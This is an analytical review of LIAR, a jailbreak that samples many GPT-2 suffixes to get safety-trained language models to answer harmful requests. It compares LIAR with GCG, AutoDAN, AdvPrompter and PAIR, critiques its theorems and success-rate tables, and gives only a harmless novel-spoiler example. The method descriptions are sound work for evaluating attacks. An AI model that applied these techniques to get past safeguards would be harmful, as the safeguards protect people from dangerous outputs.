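# LIAR: jailbreaking language models by best-of-N sampling, and how to judge the results

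## What LIAR is and where it came from

LIAR, short for "Leveraging Inference-time Alignment to jailbReak", is an automated method for getting a language model to answer harmful requests that its developers trained it to refuse. A second, much smaller language model writes many different continuations of the request. The attacker sends the request with each continuation to the first model and succeeds if any reply is unsafe. Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues introduced the method in a 2024 preprint, *LIAR*, and the same six authors published a revised account, *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, in 2026.

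### Safety training and the ways round it

Developers first train a language model on huge amounts of text from the internet, some of it objectionable, and at this stage the model will continue harmful text as readily as any other. They then give it safety training, most often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Suppose a publisher wants a chatbot that discusses its detective novels without giving away the endings. People read pairs of replies and mark the better one. When one reply names the murderer, they choose the other. A separate reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each reply a score. Further training then adjusts the chatbot's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that its replies score higher and it declines when asked who the murderer is.

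Beetham and colleagues point out that safety training makes a model's harmful replies much less likely but not impossible. LIAR depends on this, because an event with a small chance on each try becomes likely over enough tries, provided the tries differ in useful ways.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to give a reply it was trained to refuse. Suppose a publisher trains its chatbot not to reveal a novel's ending. A reader who gets the ending by posing as the novel's proofreader has jailbroken the chatbot. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, often asking the chatbot to play a character without rules, and had to rewrite their prompts for each new model. Researchers therefore turned to automatic search. Much of that work uses suffixes, which are text added after an unchanged request. For example, "Who is the murderer?" might become "Who is the murderer? Our book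 club has a bet to settle tonight."

How an attacker can search depends on their access to the target model, which is the safety-trained model under attack. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's replies, as a user of the publisher's website does. With grey-box access, the attacker also sees the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). With white-box access, the attacker has the model file and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would alter the output.

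Two measurements recur in this literature. Perplexity expresses how surprising a text is to a language model. "The butler closed the door" scores low, while the same words shuffled and sprinkled with brackets score high. For a suffix $q$ after a request $x$, Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, compute it as

$$\mathrm{PPL}(q \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t=1}^{|q|}\log p(q_t \mid x, q_{<t})\right),$$

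where $|q|$ is the number of tokens in the suffix and $p$ is the probability that the scoring model gives each token after everything before it. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. The number matters because a defender can block prompts that score too high, and such a filter catches gibberish easily.

The other measurement is the attack success rate at k, or ASR@k, which is the share of requests for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If someone asks the publisher's chatbot for the endings of ten novels, five times each, and it gives away four of them once apiece, ASR@5 is 40%, although 46 of the 50 replies were refusals. ASR@1, averaged over single attempts, is 8% for the same conversations. Paulus and colleagues defend the repeated measure because an attacker can try many times and needs only one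 success. That describes attackers fairly, but it means that an ASR figure is meaningless without its k. The figure also depends on the judge, the rule or model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe.

### Best-of-N sampling, turned round

Best-of-N sampling began as a way to make models more helpful. For example, when a user asks how to keep a basil plant alive indoors, the model writes sixteen answers, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This counts as inference-time alignment because it steers the model towards a reward while it is in use, without changing its weights. The model has to generate sixteen times as much text, but the effect is close to that of training on the same reward.

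LIAR reverses the reward so that it favours unsafe replies, and it samples prompts instead of answers. In the basil case, one model produces sixteen answers to one question, whereas in LIAR a separate model, the prompter, produces N suffixes for one harmful request. The target model then answers each extended request as it would answer any user. Varying the prompts is important. When Beetham and colleagues sent each bare request to Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, a hundred times, they got unsafe replies to far fewer requests than when they tried a hundred different suffixes.

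The prompter in the main experiments is the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters and no safety training, used without modification. It has no special knowledge of jailbreaks and no information about the target. Its suffixes are text that might come next in a web page containing the request. Generating them takes little compute, but every suffix needs a reply from the target. Beetham and colleagues concede that strict limits on the number of queries can make the attack impractical, and they consider it better suited to safety testing than to real-world misuse.

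### The suffix attacks that LIAR is measured against

The best known of these is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), introduced by Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG searches for a suffix that makes the target model likely to begin its answer with an agreeable sentence restating the request, because a model that has started to comply tends to carry on. It uses gradients to shortlist promising one-token changes to the suffix, tests a random selection of them on the model, keeps the best, and repeats. This requires white-box access but no training beforehand. In tests by Paulus and colleagues, which ran a new search for every request, finding a single suffix took about twenty minutes. The suffixes are gibberish, with perplexities near 100,000.

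An attacker without the target's weights can still use GCG indirectly. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix over many requests and several open models at once, then tried it on commercial chatbots. In 2023 the attack transferred well to OpenAI's models and poorly to Anthropic's Claude.

Two attacks from 2023 are called AutoDAN. *AutoDAN* by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) describes a genetic algorithm that starts from a jailbreak prompt written by a person and has a language model reword it into a varied population. The algorithm scores each version by how likely the target model is to begin its reply by agreeing, swaps sentences and words among the high-scoring versions, and repeats the cycle. It uses the target's token probabilities but no gradients. The score has no term for readability, but the prompts read naturally because they derive from human writing. The other AutoDAN, by Zhu and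 colleagues, builds its text one token at a time, using gradients and an explicit readability term.

Beetham and colleagues cite the first AutoDAN but describe it as a genetic search with an added loss for readability, which mixes the two methods. The AutoDAN results they report almost certainly belong to the second. For all six target models, the success rates match those that Paulus and colleagues had reported for the Zhu version (92.7% on Vicuna-7B and 20.9% on Llama 2, for example), and the perplexities differ only slightly in the decimals. LIAR's comparison is therefore best read as testing the second AutoDAN, a white-box gradient method, and not the genetic one.

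AdvPrompter (Paulus et al.) is the attack most similar to LIAR. It also uses a language model to write a suffix for each request, but it first trains that model for the task. Training alternates between two steps. The model proposes possible next tokens, and the algorithm keeps those that make the target more likely to comply while keeping the text readable. The model is then trained on the suffixes found by this search. Training requires grey-box access and took 16 to 20 hours on two A100 GPUs, depending on the size of the target. Afterward, the model generates a new suffix in a second or two.

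LIAR is essentially AdvPrompter without the training, and with the much smaller GPT-2 in place of the Llama 2 model that AdvPrompter starts from. The comparison between the two is the most informative one in the paper because it gives evidence about how much the training helps.

### Two other attacks that rely on many attempts

Hughes and colleagues also applied best-of-N to jailbreaks in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, which was released in the same month as LIAR, December 2024, and later appeared at NeurIPS 2025. Like LIAR, their attack tries many variants until one works, but it makes them by randomly capitalizing, swapping or corrupting letters in the request, so it needs no prompter. The book-club question might become "wHo is teh muRdreer?" Beetham and colleagues stress that such text looks odd to a person and has high perplexity, so a simple filter can catch it, whereas GPT-2's continuations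 are fluent.

PAIR, which Chao and colleagues published in 2023, rewrites the whole request and needs only black-box access. One language model composes a complete prompt from a handcrafted template, then revises it over several rounds using the target's replies. Beetham and colleagues ran PAIR again to see how much the revision contributes, with GPT-3.5 as the target, Mixtral as the attacking model, LlamaGuard as the judge and a limit of 90 attempts per request. ASR@90 was 98.78% with 30 starting prompts and three rounds each, compared with 92.68% with 90 fresh prompts and no revision.

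They conclude that most of PAIR's success comes from sampling. That seems right for this target and budget, though the evidence is thin. The two percentages match 81 and 76 successes out of 82 requests, so the gap is probably five requests. The test set they name has 104 requests, but no whole number of successes out of 104 gives either percentage. The same result could also be read in favour of revision, which would have cut the failures from six to one. The rerun also allowed 90 attempts, whereas Chao and colleagues advertised PAIR as working within twenty queries. Learning from each reply could matter much more with so few tries, and the rerun doesn't test that.

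Neither attack appears in LIAR's main comparison. Beetham and colleagues leave them out because an attack that changes the request may also change what it asks for, so a success may be an answer to a milder question. Keeping the request word for word reduces this risk, but a suffix can also shift the meaning, so the line between suffix attacks and rewriting attacks is less sharp than the exclusion implies. Paulus and colleagues report a case in which the added text turned a request for help with bullying into one about recognising it. The target model gave harmless advice, and their keyword judge recorded a successful attack. Beetham and colleagues themselves warn of "prompt-drift" as suffixes grow longer.

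### From speed to explanation

The preprint, titled *LIAR: Leveraging Inference Time Alignment (Best-of-N) to Jailbreak LLMs in Seconds*, presented speed as the method's main advantage. Beetham and colleagues described existing attacks as slow and resource-intensive, blamed this on a poor characterisation of the problem, and offered a method that cut the time to an attack from tens of hours to seconds. Their abstract presented the theory last, as an addition.

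By 2025 the preprint had a new title, according to the Beetham and colleagues project page: *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment: A Framework for Understanding Safety Failures in LLMs*. Under that name Beetham and colleagues published it in the proceedings of the March 2026 meeting of the European Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (EACL), in Rabat. The complaint about earlier work is now that it offers little explanation of why safety training fails, and the speed advantage has moved to the end of the abstract, as "10 to 100x faster". (Anyone searching for the paper by its acronym may also run into an unrelated attack on retrieval-augmented systems, which look up documents before answering.)

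The 2024 preprint already contained both of the paper's main results, in the opposite order, so the change of title did not come from new theorems. One result bounds how far LIAR falls short of an ideal attacker, and the other bounds Safety-Net, a proposed measure of resistance. The claim to explain why safety training fails therefore rests on mathematics first presented in support of a fast attack. The EACL version adds attacks on larger and more recent targets, including Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1, and a test of a simple defence that reminds the model to answer safely. It also moves the PAIR rerun from the main text to an appendix.

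## How the method works and what its theorems prove

LIAR's theory uses the mathematics of RLHF. Beetham and colleagues work out what an ideal prompter would write, show that nobody can sample from that prompter directly, and then use best-of-N sampling as a substitute.

### The ideal prompter

Let $\rho(q \mid x)$ be the probability that a prompter writes suffix $q$ after request $x$, and let $\rho_0$ be the original prompter, GPT-2. Beetham and colleagues look for the prompter that maximises

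$$\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\rho(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R_{\text{unsafe}}(x,q)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\rho_0(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The reward $R_{\text{unsafe}}(x,q)$ is the logarithm of the probability that the target model gives to a chosen agreeable reply, the same quantity that GCG is designed to increase. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\rho/\rho_0)$ over the new prompter's suffixes. It is zero when the two prompters are identical and grows as the new one gives more probability to text that GPT-2 would rarely generate. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the divergence is penalised. Without the penalty, the best suffix might well be gibberish.

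The solution is a standard result from work on RLHF:

$$\rho^*(q\mid x)=\frac{\rho_0(q\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R_{\text{unsafe}}(x,q)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible suffixes, so that the probabilities add up to one. To see why, rewrite the objective as $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho^*)$. Only the KL term depends on the choice of $\rho$, and it reaches its minimum of zero when $\rho=\rho^*$.

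In the publisher's chatbot example, suppose GPT-2 follows "Who is the murderer?" with the line about the book club's bet once in 1,000 tries, and with a duller sentence once in 100. The chatbot starts to comply 20% of the time after the bet and 1% of the time after the dull sentence. With $\beta=1$, the ideal prompter multiplies each suffix's original probability by the chatbot's chance of complying, so the bet becomes twice as likely as the dull sentence. With $\beta=0.5$, it multiplies by the square of that chance, so the bet becomes forty times as likely as the dull sentence.

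### Why best-of-N takes its place

Sampling from $\rho^*$ is much harder than writing it down. GPT-2 chose each token from its 50 most probable candidates and wrote up to 30 tokens, which allows about $10^{51}$ suffixes, and $Z(x)$ is a sum over all of them. The prompter cannot simply adjust its probabilities as it writes, because the reward depends on the finished suffix. According to Beetham and colleagues, generating high-probability sequences from such a distribution is NP-hard in the worst case, so no efficient general method is known. AdvPrompter deals with this difficulty by training, whereas LIAR draws $N$ suffixes from $\rho_0$ and keeps the one with the highest reward.

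That is a reasonable heuristic, but it does not sample from $\rho^*$. Amini, Vieira and colleagues point out in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) that best-of-N uses rewards only to rank the candidates. Doubling every reward changes $\rho^*$ but not the best-of-N choice. The two methods agree at the extremes. One draw gives back the original prompter, as a very large $\beta$ would, and unlimited draws find the highest-reward suffix, as $\beta$ near zero would. Between the extremes, *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that the two methods become equivalent for very long sequences, under simplifying assumptions and with $N$ growing exponentially in the length.

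Best-of-N also limits drift from the original model without an explicit penalty. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that its KL divergence from that model is at most $\log N-(N-1)/N$, or about 3.6 for $N=100$. (Earlier papers had treated this formula as exact.) LIAR's suffixes stay fluent because selection can't make any suffix more than $N$ times as likely as it was. For example, if GPT-2 would write some string of brackets once in a billion tries, best-of-100 selects it at most once in ten million.

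The experiments depart from this theory. Computing $R_{\text{unsafe}}$ requires the target's token probabilities, which a black-box attacker does not have, so Beetham and colleagues did not rank suffixes by this reward when they measured attack success. They sent every suffix to the target and checked whether a keyword judge marked any reply as unsafe. Beirami and colleagues analyse a similar procedure, "rewind-and-repeat", which draws samples until one passes a threshold. If each draw passes with probability $w$, this takes $1/w$ draws on average. The theory of LIAR uses a graded score for each suffix, whereas the experiments recorded a yes or no for one sampled reply, and that result can change when the same suffix is sent again.

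### The theorem on LIAR is about rank

In the main text, Beetham and colleagues define LIAR's shortfall as the difference in expected unsafe reward between an optimal prompter, $\rho^*_{\text{unsafe}}$, and LIAR. This optimal prompter maximises reward with no penalty for drift, so it is not the $\rho^*$ of the formula above. Their theorem is

$$\widetilde{\Delta}_{\text{sub-gap}}\le\frac{1}{N-1}\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho^*_{\text{unsafe}},\rho_0).$$

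According to the LIAR paper, the theorem shows that LIAR "provably approaches an optimal jailbreak as compute scales". But the gap in the theorem has a tilde that the gap in the definition lacks, and only Appendix C explains the difference.

The proof there begins with the gap in reward. A prompter that maximises the reward also maximises any increasing function of it, so Beetham and colleagues replace the reward $R$ with $\log F(R)$, where $F(R)$ is the share of the original prompter's suffixes that have a lower reward. The new gap has the same best prompter as the old one, but its size can be very different, although they describe the two as equivalent. Similarly, the winner of a race has both the best time and the best place, but the runner in second place may be a tenth of a second or ten minutes behind.

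The rest of the proof assumes that best-of-N maximises an expression from Amini and colleagues, $(N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log F]-\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_0)$. Amini and colleagues prove the slightly weaker result that this expression is a lower bound on the objective that best-of-N maximises. The assumption still holds in the idealised case where no two suffixes tie and each has a negligible probability. In that case best-of-N selects suffixes with density $N F^{N-1}\rho_0$, which maximises the expression, so the theorem is broadly right about rank.

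In the same idealised case the gap can be worked out exactly, with a calculation that is not in the paper. The rank of a random suffix is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of $N$ such ranks has density $Nu^{N-1}$, and the optimal prompter's rank is 1, whose logarithm is 0. The gap is

$$0-\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log u\;du=\frac{1}{N}.$$

For $N=100$ the gap is 0.01, which means that the selected suffix typically outranks about 99% of what GPT-2 writes. The calculation doesn't involve the target model, so the gap is the same for a model that complies with everything as for one that almost always refuses. LIAR's measured ASR@100, however, ranged from under 4% on Llama 2 to 100% on Falcon-7B.

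Suppose that one suffix in 10,000 works on a given request. The chance that 100 independent draws include one that works is $1-0.9999^{100}$, or about 1%. The best of the hundred outranks about 99% of GPT-2's suffixes, but it still fails about 99 times out of 100. A 95% chance of success would take about 30,000 draws. So the gap in the theorem can be small even when the attack nearly always fails. Beirami and colleagues show the same effect in a toy model with five possible outputs, the best of which has a probability of one in 10,000. In that model, best-of-N changes little after the first few draws until $N$ comes near 10,000 and the best output turns up.

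The outcome depends on how often the prompter's suffixes work. If each attempt has a 1% chance, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the probability of success as about 1% after one attempt, 60% after 90 and 98% after 400. The KL term in LIAR's theorem only weakly reflects how rare working suffixes are. For an attacker who draws from the working suffixes alone, it is 4.6 when one suffix in 100 works and 9.2 when one in 10,000 does, so it doubles while the number of draws needed grows a hundredfold.

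The bound on rank is also loose. Suppose the highest-reward suffix has 30 tokens and GPT-2 gives each a probability of one in ten. The KL divergence is then 69, and for $N=100$ the theorem limits the log-rank gap to 0.70. This guarantees only that the selected suffix typically ranks around the middle of GPT-2's output, but it actually ranks near the 99th percentile.

The theorem fails with the yes-or-no judge used in the experiments. Nearly all suffixes may tie at "no", and a failed suffix then has none below it, so its rank is zero and the logarithm is minus infinity. Counting ties in a suffix's favour removes the infinity but makes the gap even less informative. In the example with one working suffix in 10,000, the gap is about 0.0001, even though the attack fails 99% of the time.

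### What later work adds on the limits of best-of-N

Theorems about reward itself do exist. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study the selection of chatbot answers with an imperfect reward model. When $N$ is at least $C_\infty$, they show that best-of-N falls short of a comparison model's expected reward by at most a constant times

$$R_{\max}\exp(-N/C_\infty)+\sqrt{N\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

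Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error, and $C_\infty$ is the largest factor by which the comparison model makes any output more likely than the original model does. $C_\infty$ measures coverage, or how well the original model's output includes the good answers. For LIAR, if the comparison prompter writes only working suffixes and one suffix in 10,000 works, $C_\infty$ is 10,000. The first term then becomes small only once $N$ is several times 10,000, a dependence on the target that $1/N$ leaves out.

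The second term grows with $N$, because more candidates mean more chances of picking one that the reward model overrates. Huang and colleagues observed this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where accuracy rose and then fell as they drew more answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the problem as a fall in true reward while the proxy reward keeps rising. LIAR's reward is also a proxy, since a reply can open agreeably and contain nothing harmful, but its theorem treats the reward as exact. An attacker who keeps all $N$ replies cannot lose a real success by drawing more. However, the highest-scoring reply may still be harmless, and a judge's false alarms accumulate as $N$ grows.

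Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, offer the best defence of judging by rank. Block also worked on the 2025 paper that found best-of-N suboptimal for expected reward. Sriraman and Block instead score methods by win rate, which is how often the selected output beats a fresh draw from the original model. By that standard, best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is as good as any method that relies on sampling and scoring, up to a logarithmic factor. They argue that win rate suits chatbots because people who label training data compare answers rather than assign absolute scores.

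That argument carries over poorly to jailbreaks. Picking the better of two essays is useful, but an attacker needs a response that complies and gains nothing from the least firm of a hundred refusals. Sriraman and Block note that a few improbable outputs with very high rewards barely affect the win rate, and a rare working suffix is such an output. They also prove that in some cases, if the comparison model makes good outputs M times as likely, any method needs roughly M samples, even with a perfect reward model.

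Beetham and colleagues concede that their guarantees hold under "certain theoretical conditions" and may not carry over to practice. No theorem is needed to show that small chances of success add up over many attempts, but how many attempts an attack takes must be measured. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) estimates each request's unknown chance of success from the number of successes in a limited run of attempts.

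### Safety-Net

The paper's other theorem concerns the target model. Beetham and colleagues imagine two versions of it, both trained to maximise the unsafe reward. One, $\pi^*_{\text{unsafe}}$, starts from the original model as it was before safety training. The other, $\pi^*_{\text{algo}}$, starts from the safety-trained model and pays a KL penalty for moving away from it. Safety-Net is the difference in the unsafe reward they achieve on a request:

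$$\Delta_{\text{sn}}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*_{\text{unsafe}}}[R_{\text{unsafe}}(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*_{\text{algo}}}[R_{\text{unsafe}}(x,y)],$$

where $y$ is now the target's reply. For the publisher, it would measure how much more freely a chatbot gives away endings if it was trained to do so from the start than if it first learned discretion and was then retrained. A small difference means that the lessons in discretion were easy to undo. Both versions are products of training, though, and Beetham and colleagues do not show that a suffix could shift the target's replies in the same way.

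Another oddity arises when the safe reward is the unsafe reward with its sign changed, as in the paper's test. Safety training then multiplies each reply's probability by $\exp(-R_{\text{unsafe}}/\beta)$, up to normalisation, and unsafe retraining with the same $\beta$ multiplies it by $\exp(R_{\text{unsafe}}/\beta)$. The two factors cancel, so $\pi^*_{\text{algo}}$ is exactly the original model, and Safety-Net measures how far unsafe training would move a model that had never had safety training.

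The theorem puts a ceiling on Safety-Net:

$$\Delta_{\text{sn}}(x)\le\max_y\big(R_{\text{unsafe}}-R_{\text{safe}}\big)-\min_y\big(R_{\text{unsafe}}-R_{\text{safe}}\big).$$

To prove it, Beetham and colleagues note that $\pi^*_{\text{algo}}$ is optimal for its own objective, so the difference is at most $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_{\text{unsafe}}\,\|\,\pi^*_{\text{safe}})$, where $\pi^*_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety-trained model. They then substitute the closed-form solutions and replace averages over replies with the most extreme values.

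The proof is correct, but it doesn't support LIAR's conclusion that a higher bound is better for the safety-trained model. Safety-Net can be small even when the bound is high. For example, adding a single reply with an extreme reward, which neither model would ever produce, raises the bound but leaves Safety-Net unchanged. When $R_{\text{safe}}=-R_{\text{unsafe}}$, the bound is twice the range of the unsafe reward. Safety-Net is a difference between two averages of that reward, so it can never exceed the range itself, which is half the theorem's bound.

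### The test on six models

To estimate the bound, Beetham and colleagues generated ten suffixes for each request in the test set. They measured each target model's perplexity on "Sure," as the opening of its reply, where higher perplexity means the model was less likely to begin that way. The difference between the highest and lowest perplexity is the Safety-Net score. The theorem takes its maximum and minimum over possible replies, whereas this procedure fixes the reply and varies the suffix. It is also not obvious whether a higher score means a safer model. A wide spread could mean that the model is very unlikely to agree, which would suggest safety, or that some suffixes make agreement much more likely than others, which would help an attacker.

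Beetham and colleagues compared the scores with ASR@1 averaged over GCG, AutoDAN and AdvPrompter. The averages below are recalculated from the success rates in their appendix.

| Target model | Safety-Net score | Mean ASR@1 of the three attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | 253.5 | 15.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | 249.7 | 65.1% |
| Pythia-7B | 247.5 | 93.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 245.6 | 72.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 226.8 | 81.8% |
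| Falcon-7B | 211.1 | 92.9% |

The correlation is about −0.59. The negative sign fits the claim that models with higher scores are harder to jailbreak, but with only six models, a correlation at least this strong would turn up by chance about 22% of the time (p ≈ 0.22). Pythia fits the pattern worst, since it has the third-highest score but is the easiest of the six to attack. The only reason to leave it out is that it doesn't fit, and doing so strengthens the correlation to −0.77, which is still not statistically significant with five models.

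In the earlier preprint, Beetham and colleagues wrote that the scores were inversely aligned with attack success and pointed to Llama 2 and Falcon, the models at the two ends of the scale. In the EACL version, they name Pythia as an outlier and call the experiment a "proof of concept". They explain that the rewards only approximate the true safe and unsafe objectives, that they drew few samples, and that scores vary somewhat from run to run. They still suggest that developers could use Safety-Net during training as a low-compute indicator of a model's resistance.

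The saving would be modest, because a developer who has already generated ten suffixes per request can measure ASR@10 directly by letting the model answer them, which takes about 30 tokens a reply. To be useful, Safety-Net would have to predict resistance to other attacks better than ASR@10 does, and Beetham and colleagues do not report that comparison.

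## Judging the success rates and the speed claim

Most of the LIAR paper's experiments measure attack success directly. Beetham and colleagues tested on 104 of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a dataset released with GCG. Paulus and colleagues had held back the same 104 for testing. GPT-2 generated the suffixes, and the main targets were six open models from 2023. A keyword judge counted a reply as unsafe if its first 30 or so tokens contained no stock refusal phrase.

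Beetham and colleagues also tested LIAR on three other sets of requests, but only against the two Vicuna models. JailbreakBench has 100 requests, about a fifth of which overlap with AdvBench. Do-Not-Answer has 939, mostly shorter and simpler, and MaliciousInstruct has 100. ASR@100 ranged from 92.8% to 100% on Vicuna-7B and from 84.6% to 99.5% on Vicuna-13B, so LIAR's success on these models is not limited to the 104 test requests. Beetham and colleagues did not use HarmBench, a standard benchmark from 2024, so nobody can compare LIAR with the attacks that other researchers have tested on that benchmark.

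### Six targets and their average

LIAR's ASR@100 averages 79.49% over the six main targets. It ranges from 79.8% to 100% on five of them, but is 3.85% on Llama 2, or four requests out of 104.

| Target | LIAR ASR@1 | LIAR ASR@10 | LIAR ASR@100 | AdvPrompter ASR@100 | GCG ASR@1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vicuna-7B | 12.55% | 53.08% | 97.12% | 98.08% | 99.1% |
| Vicuna-13B | 10.94% | 31.35% | 79.81% | 95.19% | 95.4% |
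| Llama 2 7B | 0.65% | 2.31% | 3.85% | 28.85% | 23.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.25% | 73.94% | 96.15% | 100% | 100% |
| Falcon-7B | 71.78% | 99.33% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pythia | 75.96% | 99.81% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper gives two values for ASR@1 on Vicuna-13B, 0.94% in its main results and 10.94% in its comparison of request sets. The lower one must be a misprint. Ten attempts can succeed on at most ten times as many requests as one attempt does on average, so an ASR@1 of 0.94% would cap ASR@10 at 9.4%, but the paper reports 31.35%. The published average for ASR@1 was calculated with the misprinted value and should be 34.4%, not 32.69%.

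The GCG column comes from Paulus and colleagues, who ran GCG on AdvBench's 312 training requests against target models that always chose the most probable next token. LIAR's results are for the test requests, and its targets sampled at random. The difference in requests probably matters little, since LIAR's ASR@100 on the Vicuna models was almost the same for both sets. The difference in sampling could matter more. Without a suffix, Vicuna-7B answered none of the test requests when it always chose the most probable token, and 2.77% of them per attempt when it sampled.

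LIAR's success rate on Llama 2 rose only slightly with more attempts, reaching 9.29% after 1,000. Changing the prompter didn't help much either. Beetham and colleagues tried six, and ASR@100 stayed between 1.9% and 8.7%. (GPT-2 scored 5.77% in that test, succeeding on two more requests than in the main test, which gives an idea of the noise.) GCG did better with a single attempt, and so did a version of AdvPrompter that the LIAR paper leaves out. Paulus and colleagues first trained that version on suffixes found against Vicuna-13B, and it reached 12.5% on Llama 2 in one attempt and 46.1% in ten.

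As with Llama 2, the attack had low success rates on two newer Llama models. With GPT-2 as the prompter, ASR@100 was 6.73% on Llama 3 8B and 18.27% on Llama 3.1 8B. An appendix table gives an average of 31.97% for these two models together with Llama 2 and Vicuna-7B. The attack's average is therefore about 79% or about 32% depending on which small models are included, and neither number summarizes it well.

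### Larger and later targets

Beetham and colleagues trained AdvPrompter against Vicuna-7B and reused it on the four later models in the EACL version, so that both AdvPrompter and LIAR were black-box attacks on those models.

| Target | LIAR ASR@100 | AdvPrompter ASR@100, transferred |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.15% | 94.17% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.65% | 61.54% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 47.12% | 58.65% |
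| GPT-4.1 | 36.54% | 61.54% |

Beetham and colleagues call LIAR competitive here. That is fair for Llama 3.3 and for GPT-4.1-mini, where the two attacks' success counts differ by three requests. On GPT-4.1, however, LIAR succeeded on 38 requests and AdvPrompter on 64, even though AdvPrompter was trained only against a small model from 2023.

The result for Llama 3.3 is odd, because LIAR did much worse on the smaller and older Llama 3.1 8B. Perhaps the larger model answers many of these requests even without a suffix. The paper doesn't report success rates without a suffix for any of the four models, so we can't tell how much of the success is due to LIAR. All four models are also old, and the figures don't show how well LIAR works on current ones.

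### Separating the suffix from repetition

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that a new jailbreak that makes many attempts should have to beat repeating the plain prompt the same number of times. Otherwise, its success may come entirely from the repetition. Beetham and colleagues ran this test on one target, Vicuna-7B.

| Requests | Method | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 |
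|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AdvBench | Plain repeats | 2.77% | 6.15% | 6.73% |
| AdvBench | LIAR | 12.55% | 53.08% | 97.12% |
| MaliciousInstruct | Plain repeats | 26.57% | 42.00% | 43.00% |
| MaliciousInstruct | LIAR | 25.13% | 84.40% | 100% |

Repeating each AdvBench request 100 times succeeded on only seven of the 104 requests. If every request had the same 2.77% chance per attempt, about 94% of them would have succeeded. Those seven must have worked about 41% of the time on average, and the other 97 never worked. Repeating a request in the same words therefore helped almost not at all, while trying new suffixes succeeded on nearly every request.

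MaliciousInstruct separates the two effects even more clearly. At one attempt the suffix adds nothing, and LIAR is in fact slightly behind. At 100 attempts it succeeds on every request, against 43% for plain repeats. A typical GPT-2 suffix is no better than no suffix on these requests, but different suffixes succeed on different requests. (Prompt-drift may account for some of the gain.)

This is good evidence that the suffixes matter on Vicuna-7B, but the baseline depends heavily on the set-up. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, a keyword judge counted Vicuna-7B's first reply as a success on 30% of bare AdvBench requests, about eleven times LIAR's baseline. In the same study, Llama 2 7B was given 50 bare requests, 100 times each, with the software's default randomness. The keyword judge recorded a success on all 50. A stricter judge, which checked whether the reply was specific and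 convincing, recorded a success on half of them, and an informal reading by hand found one on about 42%.

LIAR's 100 suffixes got past a keyword judge on 3.85% of requests to the same model. An attack should not do so much worse than no attack, so differences in sampling, reply length and the list of refusal phrases probably explain most of the gap. Beetham and colleagues report no results for repeating the requests without suffixes on Llama 2, so it is unclear whether the suffixes helped there.

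Chouldechova and colleagues also found that 50 plain repeats succeeded on 83% of 160 requests to Llama 2 7B at a high temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often. They judged many of those requests harmless, so the figure overstates the danger. It still shows that a weak result for plain repeats on one model, at one setting, does not carry over to other models or settings.

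### Why variety matters

A second experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues helps explain these results. Raising the temperature of Llama 2 left the average success rate of a single attempt at about 20%, except at the highest settings. But many requests that had often worked now worked less often, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Over 49 attempts, these small gains matter far more than the losses. A request that goes from 0% to 5% per attempt gains a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, while one that drops from 90% to 60% is still almost certain to do so.

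The variety in LIAR's attack prompts comes from the prompter. Beetham and colleagues compared several prompters in attacks on Vicuna-7B, including Llama 2 7B before and after its chat and safety training.

| Prompter | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | 12.55% | 53.08% | 97.12% |
| Llama 2 7B, base | 11.61% | 54.76% | 96.97% |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 32.91% | 40.29% | 41.35% |
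| Vicuna-7B | 26.68% | 56.73% | 65.38% |

The chat version of Llama 2 starts far ahead on ASR@1 but improves little with more attempts. Its suffixes never worked on 61 of the 104 requests. On the other 43, they worked about 80% of the time, a figure found by dividing its ASR@1 by its ASR@100. Chat training probably narrows what a model writes, so its 100 suffixes repeat a few ideas in slightly different words.

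Beetham and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to model size, but their results suggest that chat training is the cause, since the base version of Llama 2 is the same size as the chat version and did as well as GPT-2. However, they did not measure how much the suffixes varied, and chat training changes the content of suffixes as well as their variety.

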